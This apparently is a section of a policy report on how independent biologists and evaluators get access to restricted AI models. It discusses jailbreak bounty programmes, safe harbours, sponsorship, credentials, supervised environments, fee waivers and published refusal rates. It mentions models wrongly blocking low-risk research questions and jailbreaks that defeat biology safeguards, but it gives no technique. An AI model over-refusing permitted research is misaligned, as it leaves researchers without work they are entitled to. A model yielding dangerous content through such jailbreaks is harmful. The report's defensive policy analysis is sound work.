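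Providers have since taken several steps that help evaluators, but have not adopted the whole proposal in their access programmes. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards across many topics, with rewards of up to $15,000. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that got past the biology safeguards on ChatGPT Agent. Participants had to apply and accept a confidentiality agreement. Both companies chose the target and the participants, and students can't easily use their findings in a thesis if they aren't allowed to publish them.

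OpenAI also offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on responsible deployment and ways to reduce AI's risks, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. It encourages early-career researchers and those with little money or institutional support to apply. However, it reviews applications only four times a year and may take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who applies in January may not start until April. Applicants also need an active affiliation or a nonprofit. Longpre and colleagues had already argued that such programmes can't replace a safe harbour, because they admit too few kinds of researchers, provide too little money and leave the company in control.

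The cybersecurity programmes don't solve the problem either. Anthropic forbids requests with stated malicious intent in every tier. An evaluator who wants to know whether Claude would help a self-declared extortionist has to write such a request, and the published rules include no exception for tests. Approval for security work also leaves the biology safeguards unchanged, so it gives no permission to test them. Evaluators should get written permission from the company before starting, and students should get it before building a thesis around the work.

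An attacker could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be an evaluator, and a successful jailbreak gives a malicious person the same dangerous answer as an honest one. Companies could reduce this risk by asking evaluators to register their accounts in advance and report what they find. They could also tell evaluators to stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, rather than collect a full set of dangerous instructions.

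### Possible remedies

#### Sponsorship by a host institution

A university could include an outside researcher in its application and supervise their work. Older systems have similar arrangements. In the United States, a guest researcher can work with dangerous pathogens at a second laboratory, and NIH trainees use genomic data under a supervisor. OpenAI's free academic seats also allow collaborators from other universities, but each needs an academic email address.

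Sponsorship would most help biologists who are between posts. The difficulty is finding a host willing to accept OpenAI's indemnity for an outsider's work. A university that hesitates to sign for its own postdocs will be even more reluctant to sign for an outsider. Providers could make sponsorship easier by capping the host's liability for a guest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic advertises a sponsorship scheme for unaffiliated biologists.

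#### Project grants

A grant lets a provider examine one project instead of a person's whole career. Anthropic already does this with research credits, and some recipients are small. Its *Rare disease research grants* names the Violet Research Institute, a nonprofit that uses Claude to analyse experiments and draft regulatory documents on extremely rare genetic diseases. Setting up a nonprofit is a lot of work for one person, but three or four unaffiliated biologists might manage it.

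These grants usually fund the use of public models. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense goes further by sponsoring the use of a restricted model for approved projects. Anthropic could do the same for recipients of its research credits by combining the biosecurity assessment with a check of the applicant's identity and laboratory. It would need to examine the riskiest projects more closely than it does for a grant.

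#### Portable researcher credentials

The immunology student proposes that OpenAI verify individual biologists once a year. Verification would include a background check, proof of work in the field such as transcripts or grant numbers, an automatic search for publications, and a questionnaire. The Taiwanese virologist suggests a simpler version based on university websites, staff cards and email addresses.

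Bryson's *When AI Rejects Your Questions* recommends counting several weak signals. A university email address would increase the trust given to an account, as would a connection through the university's private network. Bryson accepts that such a connection shows only that someone is "probably" a student or employee. Stolen university logins are common enough that this evidence shouldn't unlock work on dangerous pathogens, though it might be enough for a question about the acidity of infected cells.

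Genomics has a better technical model in researcher passports, which carry signed and dated statements from people or institutions. AI companies don't accept these passports under their published biology rules, but they have built part of such a system for their discounts. Anthropic checks that someone leads a research group, and OpenAI checks affiliation and recent publications. They could reuse these checks, with the researcher's consent, to reduce mistaken blocks on low-risk questions. A credential that depends on publications would exclude most first-year students, so a supervisor should be able to vouch for them.

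#### Supervised computing environments

A researcher could also use a restricted model inside a system that a trusted host runs and monitors. The EU's rules for platform data allow regulators to require this for sensitive datasets. For AI models, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests giving independent hackers monitored access to exploit generation. Anthropic's Claude Security already gives companies a restricted model's results without direct access to the model, but only for their own code.

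A national laboratory or a group of universities could run such an environment for people without an institution. The host would check each project, keep the logs and stop any session that went beyond the approved work. This would work well for research on exploits, because the researcher could test them on isolated machines and leave with only a report. It would protect less in biology, where a person can memorise or photograph a short answer. Someone would also have to pay for reviewers who understand the science. Neither company has announced such a service for independent researchers.

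#### Fee waivers

Providers have tried free or subsidised access more widely than other remedies. Besides the free academic seats, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised cybersecurity access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. Fee waivers help people such as the Taiwanese virologist, who says that researchers abroad often pay for their own accounts.

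Financial help solves only part of the problem, however. An independent biologist can afford a subscription more easily than an indemnity, and a discount does not help where only organisations are eligible. Waivers would be more useful if they also covered compliance costs, such as a security audit for a small university laboratory.

#### Published refusal rates and appeals

The US select agent programme publishes how many people it refuses, why, and how many appeal. AI providers could publish the same information separately for companies, universities and individuals. If a provider rejected 5% of companies and 60% of small universities, applicants would at least know that the difference needed explaining. Providers would have to combine very small groups to protect applicants' privacy.

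Appeals would help applicants who meet the written rules but are still rejected. Anthropic lets cybersecurity applicants try again after seven days, but a second application isn't an independent review. In its older rules for research credits, Anthropic says it can't reply individually to unsuccessful applicants. A short reason such as "affiliation not confirmed" would let many honest applicants correct the problem while telling an attacker very little. For suspected misuse, the provider could withhold the details and have someone who didn't make the original decision review the case.
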